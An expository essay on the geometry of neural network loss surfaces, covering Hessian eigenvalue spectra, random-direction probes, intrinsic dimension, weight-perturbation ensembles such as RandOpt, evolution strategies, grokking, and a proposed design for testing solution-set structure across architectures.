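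Suppose that a network with 1,000,000 weights has 100 eigenvalues of 10, 1,000 of −0.1, and zeros for the rest. The surface curves downward along 1,000 perpendicular directions, so the point is not a minimum. But the trace is 1,000 − 100 = 900, so the mean curvature over random directions is 0.0009. The squared eigenvalues add up to 10,010, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.00014. The mean is more than six standard deviations above zero, and the chance that a random direction curves downward is less than 1 in 10²⁹. Someone could test a billion random directions, find upward curvature in all of them, and wrongly conclude that the point is a minimum.

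Random directions also give a poor idea of how much a deliberate change could affect the loss. In this example, a random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.00045, while a step of the same length along one of the steep eigenvectors raises it by 5. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) applies the same average to fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, the expected damage to an existing ability would be proportional to the average curvature, which is usually tiny. But real fine-tuning differs systematically from random movement, so measurements along random directions can't replace measurements along the directions training takes.

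### Two-dimensional loss plots

To draw a loss surface, researchers often choose two perpendicular directions v and w and compute the loss at θ + xv + yw over a grid of x and y values. The curvature at the centre of the plot is a 2 × 2 matrix. If the directions are random, both diagonal entries are close to tr(H)/n, and the off-diagonal entry vᵀHw averages zero. In the example with a million weights, the diagonal entries are about 0.0009 and the off-diagonal entry is typically about 0.0001. Almost every random pair of directions therefore produces a similar, fairly round bowl, although the full Hessian has eigenvalues from −0.1 to 10.

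Böttcher and Wheeler showed that saddle points rarely look like saddle points in random projections and on average look like minima, maxima or nearly flat regions, depending on the mean curvature. They propose plotting the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues instead. In the example, a unit step raises the loss by 5 along one eigenvector and lowers it by 0.05 along the other, so the fall is visible only if the plot can show a change 100 times smaller than the rise.

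Plots along eigenvectors have the opposite bias, because they show only the two most extreme directions. The plot would look the same whether the surface curved downward in 1,000 directions or in just one. A two-dimensional plot is also a flat slice, so it can miss solutions that lie along a curve. For example, if the solutions form the hyperbola ab = 1, the straight line from (1, 1) along the flat direction reaches (2, 0), where the loss is ½. A plot along that line shows a bowl with a single minimum, even though the solutions continue endlessly along the hyperbola in both directions.

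### Training in a random subspace

Researchers can also train a network inside a random subspace with more than two dimensions. They fix the starting weights θ₀, draw a random matrix P with n rows and D columns, and train only the D entries of z in θ = θ₀ + Pz. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest D that reaches a chosen level of performance. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which small random subspaces were enough to fine-tune language models, and larger models needed fewer dimensions.

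A low intrinsic dimension suggests a high-dimensional solution set. Suppose the exact fits satisfy k independent linear equations. A random D-dimensional subspace then almost always contains an exact fit if D is at least k, and almost never does if D is smaller. The intrinsic dimension is therefore k, the number of dimensions the equations remove. With a million weights and 900 equations, the intrinsic dimension is 900 and the solution set has 999,100 dimensions.

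The starting point affects the chance that a random subspace contains an exact fit when the solution set is curved, but not when the equations are linear. In the two-weight network, a random subspace with D = 1 is a random line through the starting weights. Half of all lines through the origin contain an exact fit, because both weights must have the same sign along the line. With the same network and data, three quarters of lines through (2, 0) contain one, and all lines through (3, 3) do.

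Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks Zone*, concluded that intrinsic dimension similarly depends on the starting weights in image classifiers. Training in a random subspace reached high accuracy when the subspace passed through a thick spherical shell around the origin, and standard ways of choosing initial weights place networks in this shell. A network's intrinsic dimension is therefore weak evidence about the dimension of its solution set unless other starting points give the same value.

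They also found that the ratio tr(H)/√tr(H²) is unusually large in the shell, and interpreted this as a sign of local convexity. By the formulas above, the ratio is about √2 times the mean curvature along random directions divided by the standard deviation of that curvature. A large value means nearly all random directions curve upward, but the Hessian can still have many negative eigenvalues. The example with 1,000 negative eigenvalues has a ratio of about 9.

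### Improved models near pretrained weights

Gan and Isola also use random directions to measure solution density, the share of random perturbations that improve a pretrained model. For a model with weights θ and test score s, the density at margin m is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where ε adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. They set σ to 0.005 for their density measurements. This is small for a single weight, but the total distance is about σ√n, which comes to roughly 110 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and 890 for one with 32 billion.

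Gan and Isola found that density rose with model size at every margin they tested. In one comparison, they tested 500 perturbed Qwen2.5 models at each size and counted how many scored at least as well as the original. From 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They call the region around a large pretrained model a thicket of task experts.

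They illustrate this with two-dimensional maps of 1,000 perturbed models, in which small models appear to sit on peaks of accuracy and large ones in valleys. The maps are projections rather than slices, so the models also differ in all the directions the maps leave out. Random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to each other in such a large space, so two models close together on a map are usually about as far apart in weight space as any other pair. The colours show how common improvement is, but the apparent hills and valleys needn't correspond to regions of weight space.

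A smaller experiment suggests that the density depends on the pretraining data. Gan and Isola trained a network to predict the next value of a curve and tested it on a straight line. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, random perturbations produced many different continuations, some better than the unperturbed network's. After pretraining on straight lines only, the unperturbed network was already nearly perfect, so there was little to improve. Without pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed the predictions.

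To check whether the improved models are specialists, they ranked 500 perturbed models on each of seven tasks and computed one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are uncorrelated on average. It rose with model size, which they take as evidence that different perturbations improve different abilities. But the result would also be close to 1 if all 500 models were equally good and their scores differed only because of measurement noise.

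In a method they call RandOpt, Gan and Isola draw up to 5,000 perturbed models, keep the 50 that score best on 200 training questions, and let those 50 vote on each new question. On GSM8K, this raised a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to 86.7% accuracy. RandOpt corrected a wrong answer on 12.3% of the questions. On another 19.0%, the original answer was right, but the automatic checker had rejected its format. Gan and Isola define an expert as any model that scores higher on the benchmark, so a model that only fixes its formatting qualifies.

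### Low-dimensional curvature in fine-tuning

Evolution strategies train models without computing gradients. Each step draws N random perturbations of the weights, scores the perturbed models, and moves the original weights by an average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) found that N = 30 was enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights, although earlier work had used 10,000 or more for models with millions of weights or fewer. This is puzzling because in a space that large, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular useful direction. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this makes the method ineffective and unstable for large language models, and restricts the search to a small space built from directions known to reduce the loss.

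Liang and colleagues propose that most of the improvement depends on a small number of high-curvature directions, and that this number doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weights. If only k directions affect the score, whether a perturbation helps depends only on its k components along them. Adding a billion weights that don't affect the score doesn't change the share of perturbations that help. Many different perturbations can then produce the same improvement because they have the same k components.

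They didn't measure any Hessian spectra. One piece of indirect evidence is that the score often rises early in fine-tuning and later falls, even on the training questions. They explain this with a simple model in which the score has a quadratic peak and every step adds random noise. In this model, the weights move quickly toward the peak along steep directions, while noise slowly builds up along flatter ones. They simulate it with 16 directions of curvature 1 and 112 of curvature 0.05.

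According to the formula, when steps are small, every direction with positive curvature contributes almost equally to the final drop in score, though flatter directions take longer to do so. In the simulated example, the 112 flatter directions cause about seven eighths of the final drop. Liang and colleagues derive their effective dimension from this formula, so it is close to the rank of the curvature matrix. If the spectrum is a power law with no exact zeros, the effective dimension is close to the number of weights, which is hard to describe as low. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that saddle points and movement between basins could cause the score to rise and fall.

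Their other evidence comes from random perturbations of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On three tasks, they drew 240 perturbations for each combination of model and noise scale, then estimated the average improvement from picking the best of N. At a noise scale of σ = 0.0003, the improvement grew quickly up to an N of about 30 to 40 and slowly after that, and larger models didn't need a larger N.

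The slowing growth is weak evidence about curvature. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of N is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for N = 10, 2.0 for N = 30 and 2.2 for N = 50, regardless of the number of weights. Liang and colleagues note that such diminishing returns are generic. They consider the finding that improvements remained available in larger models more important.

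That finding has a simpler possible explanation. A pretrained model minimises its pretraining loss, so it usually isn't at a peak of the score on a particular task. Suppose the score has a nonzero gradient g there, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter. To first order, the score changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ|g|. Curvature lowers the score by ½σ²T on average, where T is the total downward curvature of the score. As σ shrinks, the curvature term vanishes faster than the slope term, so about half of all small perturbations improve the score. This holds in any number of dimensions and for any Hessian spectrum.

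At larger noise scales, the concentration of curvature does matter. Suppose the slope changes the score by a normal random amount with standard deviation 1, and curvature lowers it by 2 on average. If the curvature is spread evenly over millions of directions, it lowers the score by almost exactly 2 for every perturbation, and only 2.3% of perturbations improve the score. If the curvature is all in one direction, many perturbations move very little in that direction, and about 21% improve the score. This supports the mechanism that Liang and colleagues propose. But about 21% would also improve the score if the curvature were spread evenly and its total were 60% lower. We therefore can't tell from the share of improving perturbations whether curvature is concentrated in a few directions or its total is low.

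In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues measured how the effect of noise changes during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 perturbations per step and a noise scale of σ = 0.001. Around the pretrained weights, the average score hardly changed as the noise grew, while the spread of scores grew roughly in proportion to σ, as one would expect if slope dominated. After 100 steps, larger perturbations consistently lowered the score. The share of perturbed models that beat the current model fell to zero partway through training, but the model kept improving.

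Training could still improve the model because some bad perturbations lower the score less than others. The update gives more weight to these, and the component they share points towards higher scores. In a simplified analysis by Dailey and colleagues, with n weights and N perturbations, a step with learning rate α moves the weights by α along the gradient on average, and by about α√(n/N) in random directions perpendicular to it. With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the random part of the step is about 15,000 times as long as the part along the gradient.

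This needn't ruin the model. By the random-direction formula, the random part has squared length α²n/N and average curvature T/n, so it lowers the score by about ½α²T/N. The number of weights, n, cancels out. A small population can therefore work whenever the total curvature T is low enough relative to the slope, however many directions contribute to it.

The results also show that solution density depends on the noise scale as well as the model. Later in training, the density at σ = 0.001 was zero even though the next update usually improved the model. With σ between 0.0001 and 0.00025, some perturbations did beat the current model, but training at those scales made much less progress. Dailey and colleagues attribute the slower progress to noise in the scores, which hides small differences between perturbations.

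### Similar gains from a frozen model

If RandOpt's gains came from experts in the surrounding weight space, those gains should require changes to the weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then perturbed less and less of the model. On Countdown, the original OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6%, and a vote of 50 models with all weights perturbed scored 90.8%. Perturbing a single component of the model's first block, such as one weight matrix, recovered at least 85% of this gain.

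Dufour and colleagues next left all the weights unchanged. For each candidate, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's score at every position and for every question. The model always picks the token with the highest score, so this makes a candidate slightly more likely to use some words throughout, without changing its internal computation. They again kept the 50 candidates that did best on 200 training questions and combined their answers by vote. This scored 90.7% on Countdown, almost the same as perturbing all the weights.

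The table shows results from a closer comparison, which used RandOpt's released prompts, data and scoring code, with 5,000 candidates for each kind of perturbation. The last column shows the result of a vote among 50 answers randomly sampled from the original model, with no selection of candidates.

| Model and task | Original | All weights perturbed | Fixed output bias | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
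| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |

The fixed output bias did significantly better than perturbing the weights in three of 28 combinations of model and task and significantly worse in three, with the difference within statistical error in the other 22. Sampling and voting alone accounted for most of the gain in the stronger models, while selecting good candidates first also mattered for weaker models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

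Some of the gains involve no skill at the task. On USPTO, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 6.3% to 31.9% with either kind of perturbation, the same score a program would get by always naming the most common reaction type.

These results weaken the argument that such large gains require experts near the pretrained weights, because an ensemble with unchanged weights can achieve them too. The gains alone are therefore not evidence about the shape of the loss surface. But the results don't prove that weight perturbations work in the same way as output biases, since two methods can reach the same accuracy by correcting different answers.

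Dufour and colleagues also looked for structure among the 50 best perturbations of OLMo-3-7B on Countdown. The best one gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones, so luck accounted for much of the apparent gain. Averaging two selected perturbations and rescaling the result to their original length gave a model that scored about as well as the two perturbed models. The same was true of randomly chosen perturbations, so the lack of a barrier between the selected models isn't evidence that they lie in a special region of good models.

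They found no sign that the selected perturbations pointed in similar directions either. The average cosine between pairs was 0.00006, within the standard deviation of 0.0045 for random pairs. This is evidence against a narrow cone of good directions, but not against the theory of Liang and colleagues. If all 50 perturbations helped because they shared one component that was 2.5 standard deviations above average, that component would add only about a billionth to the cosine in a space of 7 billion dimensions.

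Dufour and colleagues looked for experts more directly in a test on images. They perturbed DINOv3, a vision model with 6.7 billion weights, and trained a new classifier on each perturbed model's features. If some perturbations produced features better suited to a new kind of image, the new classifiers should have been more accurate. On two data sets whose test images differed from the training images, accuracy on the hardest group rose by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Adding fixed biases to the original classifier's scores raised it by 6.2 and 5.0 points. A simple correction for how often the classifier chose each class produced most or all of that gain.

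The density measurements themselves remain unexplained. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured density up to 32 billion. The two studies also used different noise scales. Dufour and colleagues could predict 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred token from a first-order approximation of the scores at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. The approximation is therefore poor near σ = 0.005, which Gan and Isola used.

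Newer experiments give some evidence of high density. When Dufour and colleagues perturbed single matrices in the first block of OLMo-3-7B, between 92% and 98% of the perturbed models beat the original on the 200 selection questions, depending on the matrix. A slope alone can't explain this, because reversing a perturbation would then reverse its effect, so only about half of the perturbations would help. The original model may be less accurate than most of the models around it, as Gan and Isola suggest, or it may have done unusually poorly on those 200 questions. On 200 other questions, models with random perturbations to all their weights averaged 69.4%, compared with 67.7% for the original, a difference of about three questions.

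## What a replication across architectures would require

Almost every trained network that researchers have measured has a large bulk of Hessian eigenvalues near zero. Other curvature findings change with the architecture, the task or the training method, so a general claim about solution sets needs evidence from several kinds of network.

### Width and number of classes

Huang and colleagues measured how the share of flat directions depends on a network's size and task. They trained small convolutional networks of five widths to classify small photographs from 7, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used three random seeds for each combination of width and number of classes, which gave 75 networks with about 76,000 to 2.7 million weights. All reached 100% training accuracy.

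A direction counted as flat if moving along it by 1% of the weight norm raised the output-matching loss by at most 0.05. At every tolerance tested, the share of flat directions rose with width and fell with the number of classes.

We can predict both trends by counting constraints, without any measurement. Huang and colleagues matched the outputs on 512 training images, which meant matching 3,584 scores for a network with 7 classes and 51,200 for one with 100. Each score removes at most one flat direction. The table shows the minimum number of flat directions this implies.

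| Width | Classes | Weights | Scores to match | Minimum flat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 75,703 | 3,584 | 95.3% |
| 16 | 100 | 81,748 | 51,200 | 37.4% |
| 96 | 7 | 2,673,703 | 3,584 | 99.9% |
| 96 | 100 | 2,709,508 | 51,200 | 98.1% |

The tolerance also becomes stricter as classes are added, because the loss sums the squared changes in all the scores. A loss of 0.05 allows a typical change of about 0.12 per score with 7 classes, but only 0.03 with 100. The number of training images grew too, from 2,100 to 30,000. The sweep therefore can't separate the effect of task difficulty from the effects of the number of scores held fixed and the amount of data.

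More probe images would help a replication. Arjevani points out that the near-zero bulk of the Hessian spectrum persists even when training examples far outnumber weights. In that case, a shortage of examples no longer guarantees flat directions, so any that remain are more informative about the network.

Huang and colleagues also measured the curvature along the directions their walks followed, divided by the number of images and classes. It generally rose with the number of classes and fell with width at all four flatness thresholds. This result doesn't follow from constraint counting. But the thresholds were relative to the largest eigenvalue, so a larger top eigenvalue would have let the walks follow steeper directions. A step of fixed length is also usually a smaller relative change in a wider network. Huang and colleagues suggest that higher curvature around solutions could explain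 why solutions to harder tasks seem to fall into separate basins, although they didn't look for other basins in the sweep.

### Local curvature and connecting paths

An earlier survey, *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021), covered many more settings and compared curvature with connectivity directly. It trained thousands of models, including two families of convolutional networks for images and transformers for German–English translation. It varied network size, the amount and quality of the data, and training noise, mainly through the batch size.

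For each setting, the original study measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace, and searched for curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. In the main experiment, which averaged five runs per setting, the Hessian measurements and the barriers along these paths changed at different settings. Some settings had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues as others but had high barriers between their solutions and lower test accuracy.

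Yang and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels and found some that lay in very flat regions yet generalised poorly. They suspected that earlier studies had linked flatness to good generalisation partly because researchers mostly examined good models trained on good data.

A better path search might have removed some of the barriers, and neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue gives the number of flat directions. The survey is still good evidence against inferring connectivity from these two common curvature measures. A study that varied only the random seed would have stayed within one setting and missed the disagreement.

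### Convolutional networks and transformers

Power-law Hessian spectra are among the better candidates for a finding that holds across architectures. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported them in well-trained networks, and *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported them in both convolutional networks and large language models. All five people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second, so the second is not an independent replication. The spectra that Meterez and colleagues measured provide more independent support.

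Two architectures can share a spectral shape but differ in how informative their curvature is. Tang and colleagues found that standard sharpness measures, which often predict how well convolutional networks generalise, were nearly useless for language models, where the power law was a better predictor.

Calvo (2026), in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, compared individual layers. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix can be split into perpendicular directions of decreasing strength σ. Calvo measured the curvature h along the strongest of these directions and fitted the relation

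h ∝ σ^α.

If one direction has a tenth of another's gradient strength, it has a hundredth of the other's curvature when α is 2 and a tenth when α is 1. The exponent α averaged about 2 in convolutional layers. In a small version of GPT-2, it averaged 1.3 in the attention layers and 1.0 in the other hidden layers.

Much of this apparent difference between architectures seems to depend on the task. A small vision transformer classifying ten kinds of image had an exponent of about 2, like the convolutional networks. When Calvo switched GPT-2 from predicting text to choosing between two classes, its exponent also moved towards 2. Calvo concludes that a lower exponent requires both layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity, and a large number of outputs.

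The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the final layer of ResNet-50, the exponent was 0.90 with 200 classes and 2.83 with 1,000. Calvo's theory explains both values by assigning the extra classes different effects at the two scales. The fits also covered only the strongest gradient directions, typically 20 per layer, so they don't show how many directions are flat.

The choice of loss can also affect the Hessian's structure. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which the Hessian's largest entries lay in blocks along the diagonal, a pattern that disappeared under squared error. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2025) note in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* that transformers are more often used with adaptive optimisers, layer normalisation and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. Any of these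 could cause a difference in curvature between a standard transformer and a standard convolutional network.

### Two sizes of a grokking transformer

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but answers new examples correctly only after much more training. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested whether flatness causes this late improvement. The networks were transformers with one layer (about 227,000 weights) or two layers (about 427,000 weights), trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113.

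Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so steers training away from sharp minima. Some used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and some used both. Each combination of network, task and training settings had five seeds. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although their largest Hessian eigenvalues were by far the lowest. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised.

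The result held at both sizes, but the two networks had the same width and differed only in depth, so this is a replication within one architecture family. The training method affected curvature far more than size did. Part of the difference in curvature may come from how confident the networks are. Weight decay tends to keep a network's output scores smaller, which leaves a higher cross-entropy loss and more curvature even when every answer is right.

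Harwani also constructs two networks by hand that fit the same data. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the target is the product of the first two entries. One network memorises the data with a separate hidden unit for each training example. The other implements the rule with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two entries. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is the same for both networks.

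With ten entries per input, 500 random training examples and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1, the Hessian eigenvalues of both networks sum to 12, but they are distributed very differently. The memorising network has 500 non-zero eigenvalues, all equal to 0.024. The network that learned the rule is sharper, because it has only 36 non-zero eigenvalues, which average 0.33.

The example also shows why the share of flat directions is hard to compare across networks of different sizes. The memorising network has 6,000 weights and 500 steep directions, so 92% of its directions are flat. The four-unit network has 48 weights, and 25% of its directions are flat. Adding 496 units that never activate on the training data would raise that share to 99.4% without changing any training output.

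Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, compared three sizes of transformer on a similar task, with one, two and four layers and widths of 64, 128 and 256. They varied the learning rate and weight decay. Training and validation accuracy rose together in more settings for the smallest network than for the middle one, and rarely did so for the largest. They infer that larger networks have more solutions that fit the training examples but not the validation examples. They didn't measure the Hessian in this comparison, and a range of learning rates that suits one size may not suit another.

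They also found that how the data are split can prevent grokking. When they always put a sum and its reversed form, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, on the same side of the split, validation accuracy stayed low. They repeated this with ten seeds and different splits.

Harwani's split also keeps the two forms on the same side, because it divides unordered pairs, and it uses only 30% of them for training instead of half. Yet almost all the runs with weight decay generalised. The networks and training settings differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. But a result that was consistent across ten seeds in one laboratory's setup didn't hold in another's.

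### Why more seeds are not enough

Suppose that we want to know the average of some curvature measure, such as the flat share, across architectures in general. Architectures differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.10, and seeds of the same architecture differ with a standard deviation of 0.05. With A architectures and S seeds of each, the standard error of the average is

√(0.10²/A + 0.05²/(AS)).

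If we train 100 seeds of one architecture, the standard error is 0.05/√100 = 0.005 for that architecture, but about 0.10 for architectures in general, because more seeds don't reduce the variation between architectures.

| Design | Networks trained | Standard error for architectures in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 architecture, 100 seeds | 100 | 0.100 |
| 5 architectures, 1 seed each | 5 | 0.050 |
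| 5 architectures, 20 seeds each | 100 | 0.045 |
| 20 architectures, 5 seeds each | 100 | 0.023 |

Five networks with different architectures are more informative than 100 networks with the same architecture, and training 20 seeds of each adds little. A few seeds per architecture are still necessary to distinguish differences between architectures from differences between runs.

The formula optimistically treats the architectures as independent draws from a wider population. Five widths of the same convolutional network are closer to one architecture than to five, so the 75 networks in Huang and colleagues' sweep provide little evidence about transformers. Even five independent architectures give only a rough estimate of how much architectures vary. If the standard deviation measured across them is 0.10, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.06 to 0.29, assuming a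 normal distribution.

A replication should report results for each architecture as well as the average, because an average can also hide a reversal. If adding width raises the flat share by 0.2 in three architectures and lowers it by 0.1 in two, the average is a rise of 0.08, which matches the change in none of the five.

### Choosing the claim and the networks

None of these studies proposes a full design for testing claims about solution sets across architectures. The design described here combines methods from individual studies with additions that address the problems above and those found in earlier measurements.

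A replication across architectures starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "Solutions are structured" is too vague, because almost any spectrum could support it. A claim about surfaces can specify how far the weights can move. For example, one could claim that, after removing known symmetries, the weights of a trained network can move by 5% of their norm while the output-matching loss stays below 0.01, and that this distance does not shrink when the limit is lowered to 0.0001.

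The second condition distinguishes a surface of solutions from a narrow valley around a single solution. If the loss rises quadratically along a direction, lowering the loss limit 100-fold reduces the distance a path can go within it to a tenth. If the loss rises as the fourth power, the distance falls to about a third. On a continuous surface of exact matches, a path that follows the surface can be equally long at both limits. The researcher should fix the distances, limits and required number of successes before measuring.

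The networks should come from several families, such as fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, with at least two or three sizes of each. Testing different sizes shows whether a result is specific to small networks, but not whether it holds across families. The families should share several tasks, with the same loss function and overlapping numbers of outputs. Calvo's results show that without a shared task, an effect of having thousands of outputs can look like an effect of attention.

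A replication would also need to train each architecture family with more than one optimiser. If all the transformers use Adam and all the convolutional networks use SGD, a difference in curvature could come from either the architecture or the optimiser. Some combinations will train badly, and the results should report them as failures because leaving them out would bias the comparison.

The networks also need similar training losses, not just equal accuracy. In one of Tian and colleagues' runs, the training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 after accuracy had reached 100%. For a two-class classifier, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. When p is close to 1, this is almost equal to the loss. If nothing else changed, a tenfold fall in loss would therefore reduce the Gauss–Newton curvature about tenfold,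 and many more directions would count as flat under a fixed threshold.

The gradient should also be small, since a point on a slope can have flat directions. The remaining slope should change the loss over the planned distance by much less than the permitted amount. The output-matching loss avoids this problem, but a claim about all networks that perform the task also requires the training loss.

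### Measuring flat directions in the same way

A replication would need to use the same estimator, at the same numerical precision, for every network. Calvo discarded Hessians calculated from differences between gradients because half of the curvatures were negative when they shouldn't have been, and the fitted relation explained only about 17% of the variation. Granziol and Juarev use such differences for their largest models and report small errors at 32-bit precision. If researchers used gradient differences for transformers and exact products for convolutional networks, a difference between the methods could look like a difference between architectures.

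The same method can be less accurate on some networks than on others. In Granziol and Juarev's analysis, the smallest achievable error grows as the gradient's length to the power 2/3, so a gradient 1,000 times longer makes the error 100 times larger if the other factors stay the same.

Calibrating the estimator on known spectra would reveal such errors. Meterez and colleagues did this with artificial matrices. Linear networks would also work because their exact number of zero eigenvalues is known. The linear network described earlier, with 2,720 weights, has 2,080 zero eigenvalues at an exact fit, so a reliable estimator should find about that many. It should also detect small positive eigenvalues deliberately added near the flatness threshold.

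The threshold should depend on how much the outputs change. Huang and colleagues' tolerance does this, but it needs two adjustments for comparisons between tasks. The permitted change should be averaged over outputs, so that adding classes doesn't make the tolerance stricter. The replication should also repeat the measurement with more probe images until the number of flat directions stops falling. If the number keeps falling as fast as the added images introduce constraints, it mostly reflects the choice of probes.

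Different architectures also have different numbers of symmetry directions. The attention layer in Harwani's networks has four heads, each with 32 internal dimensions. In each head, any invertible 32 × 32 change of coordinates can be built into the two matrices that compare tokens without changing the head's output, which gives 32² = 1,024 symmetry directions. The two matrices that carry information onwards give another 1,024. The four heads together have 8,192, while a layer of 512 ReLU units has only 512 from rescaling. Normalisation adds others, because multiplying all the weights that feed a normalised layer by the same positive number leaves the layer's output almost unchanged.

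To remove these directions, one can calculate them from the architecture, project them out of weight space and compute the spectrum in the remaining space. One also needs to put the networks on a common scale, since rescaling changes the other eigenvalues. On the hyperbola ab = 1, this would mean measuring every solution at (1, 1) rather than where training stopped. In a ReLU network, one could balance the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit.

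This won't remove every flat direction that comes from symmetry. Arjevani shows that a Hessian can have symmetries that the weights themselves lack, because they come from the data and from how the outputs respond to weight changes. For data drawn from 15 clusters, Arjevani considers a highly symmetric network close to the trained one, in which only 29 Hessian eigenvalues stay clearly above zero, however many weights there are. The approximate symmetries that Kühn and Rosenow found would also remain after an exact projection. A remaining flat direction is therefore only a candidate for a different solution, and a replication would need to move the weights along it to check.

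### Moving away from the trained network

Following a direction requires steps of finite size, with corrections like those in Huang and colleagues' walks. The distance should be the same fraction of the weight norm in every network, measured after balancing the scales.

A replication would need to test the networks at the end of a walk on data the walk did not use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs on a limited set of images doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. Held-out examples from the same source would show whether the walk preserved the function or only its outputs on the chosen images, and unusual inputs might reveal differences that ordinary inputs don't. To show that a network's internal mechanism has changed, one would also have to rule out a mere change of coordinates and check that the network uses whatever is new in it.

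A replication should compare several kinds of subspace, because any single subspace may contain directions with unusual properties. These should include the flattest directions, the steepest ones, directions that training recently followed, and random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Each kind needs several random draws, and all should use the same step lengths.

Random baselines measure different things depending on whether they include corrections. Straight random steps without corrections measure how thick the low-loss region is. Random steps with corrections can also follow the region, because the correction removes much of the movement along steep directions. If they travel as far as the Hessian-guided walk, then exploring the region didn't require knowing the curvature, though the region may still be a surface. A walk steered toward unusual networks also needs a steered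 baseline, since it will find more of them than a random walk will.

Walks also miss regions separate from the one where they start, so the replication needs to search for paths between independently trained networks, both before and after matching their symmetries. Huang and colleagues report that they explored more widely when they alternated their walks with a global search method. This combination may help find regions that neither training nor a local walk would reach.

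A modest replication might use five architecture families, three sizes, three tasks, two optimisers and three seeds, for a total of 270 networks. This is feasible for small networks, since Harwani trained 400 for the arithmetic experiments alone. For large networks, the obstacle is the memory needed to compute accurate spectra. The uncertainty about architectures in general would still come mainly from having only five families.

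### Results for and against structure

The two main senses of "structured", surfaces and clusters, need different evidence.

| Result | What it would mean for "structured" |
|---|---|
| In most families, corrected walks go equally far as the loss limit falls, beyond what symmetries allow | For continuous surfaces |
| The walks get shorter in proportion to a power of the limit | Against surfaces, and for narrow valleys around single solutions |
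| Only walks along symmetry directions keep their length | For surfaces made of copies of one network, but against a variety of solutions |
| Straight steps go about equally far in steep, flat and random directions | Against a thin surface at that limit, because the region is thick in every direction |
| Groups of solutions have low-loss paths within them and high barriers between them, whichever optimiser or path search is used | For clusters |
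| A better path search or another optimiser joins the groups | Against separate clusters |
| The result appears in only one family | For a claim about that family, not about neural networks in general |

A negative result doesn't prove that no path exists, because a walk can stop early if its steps are too large or its corrections too weak, and a path search can miss a path. Both methods should first be tested on networks where the answer is known, such as linear networks with a known surface of solutions, and should find the paths there. They should also be tested on an artificial loss with isolated minima, such as a⁴ + b⁴ extended to many dimensions. If a method finds long paths there as the limit falls, its positive results on real networks can't be trusted.
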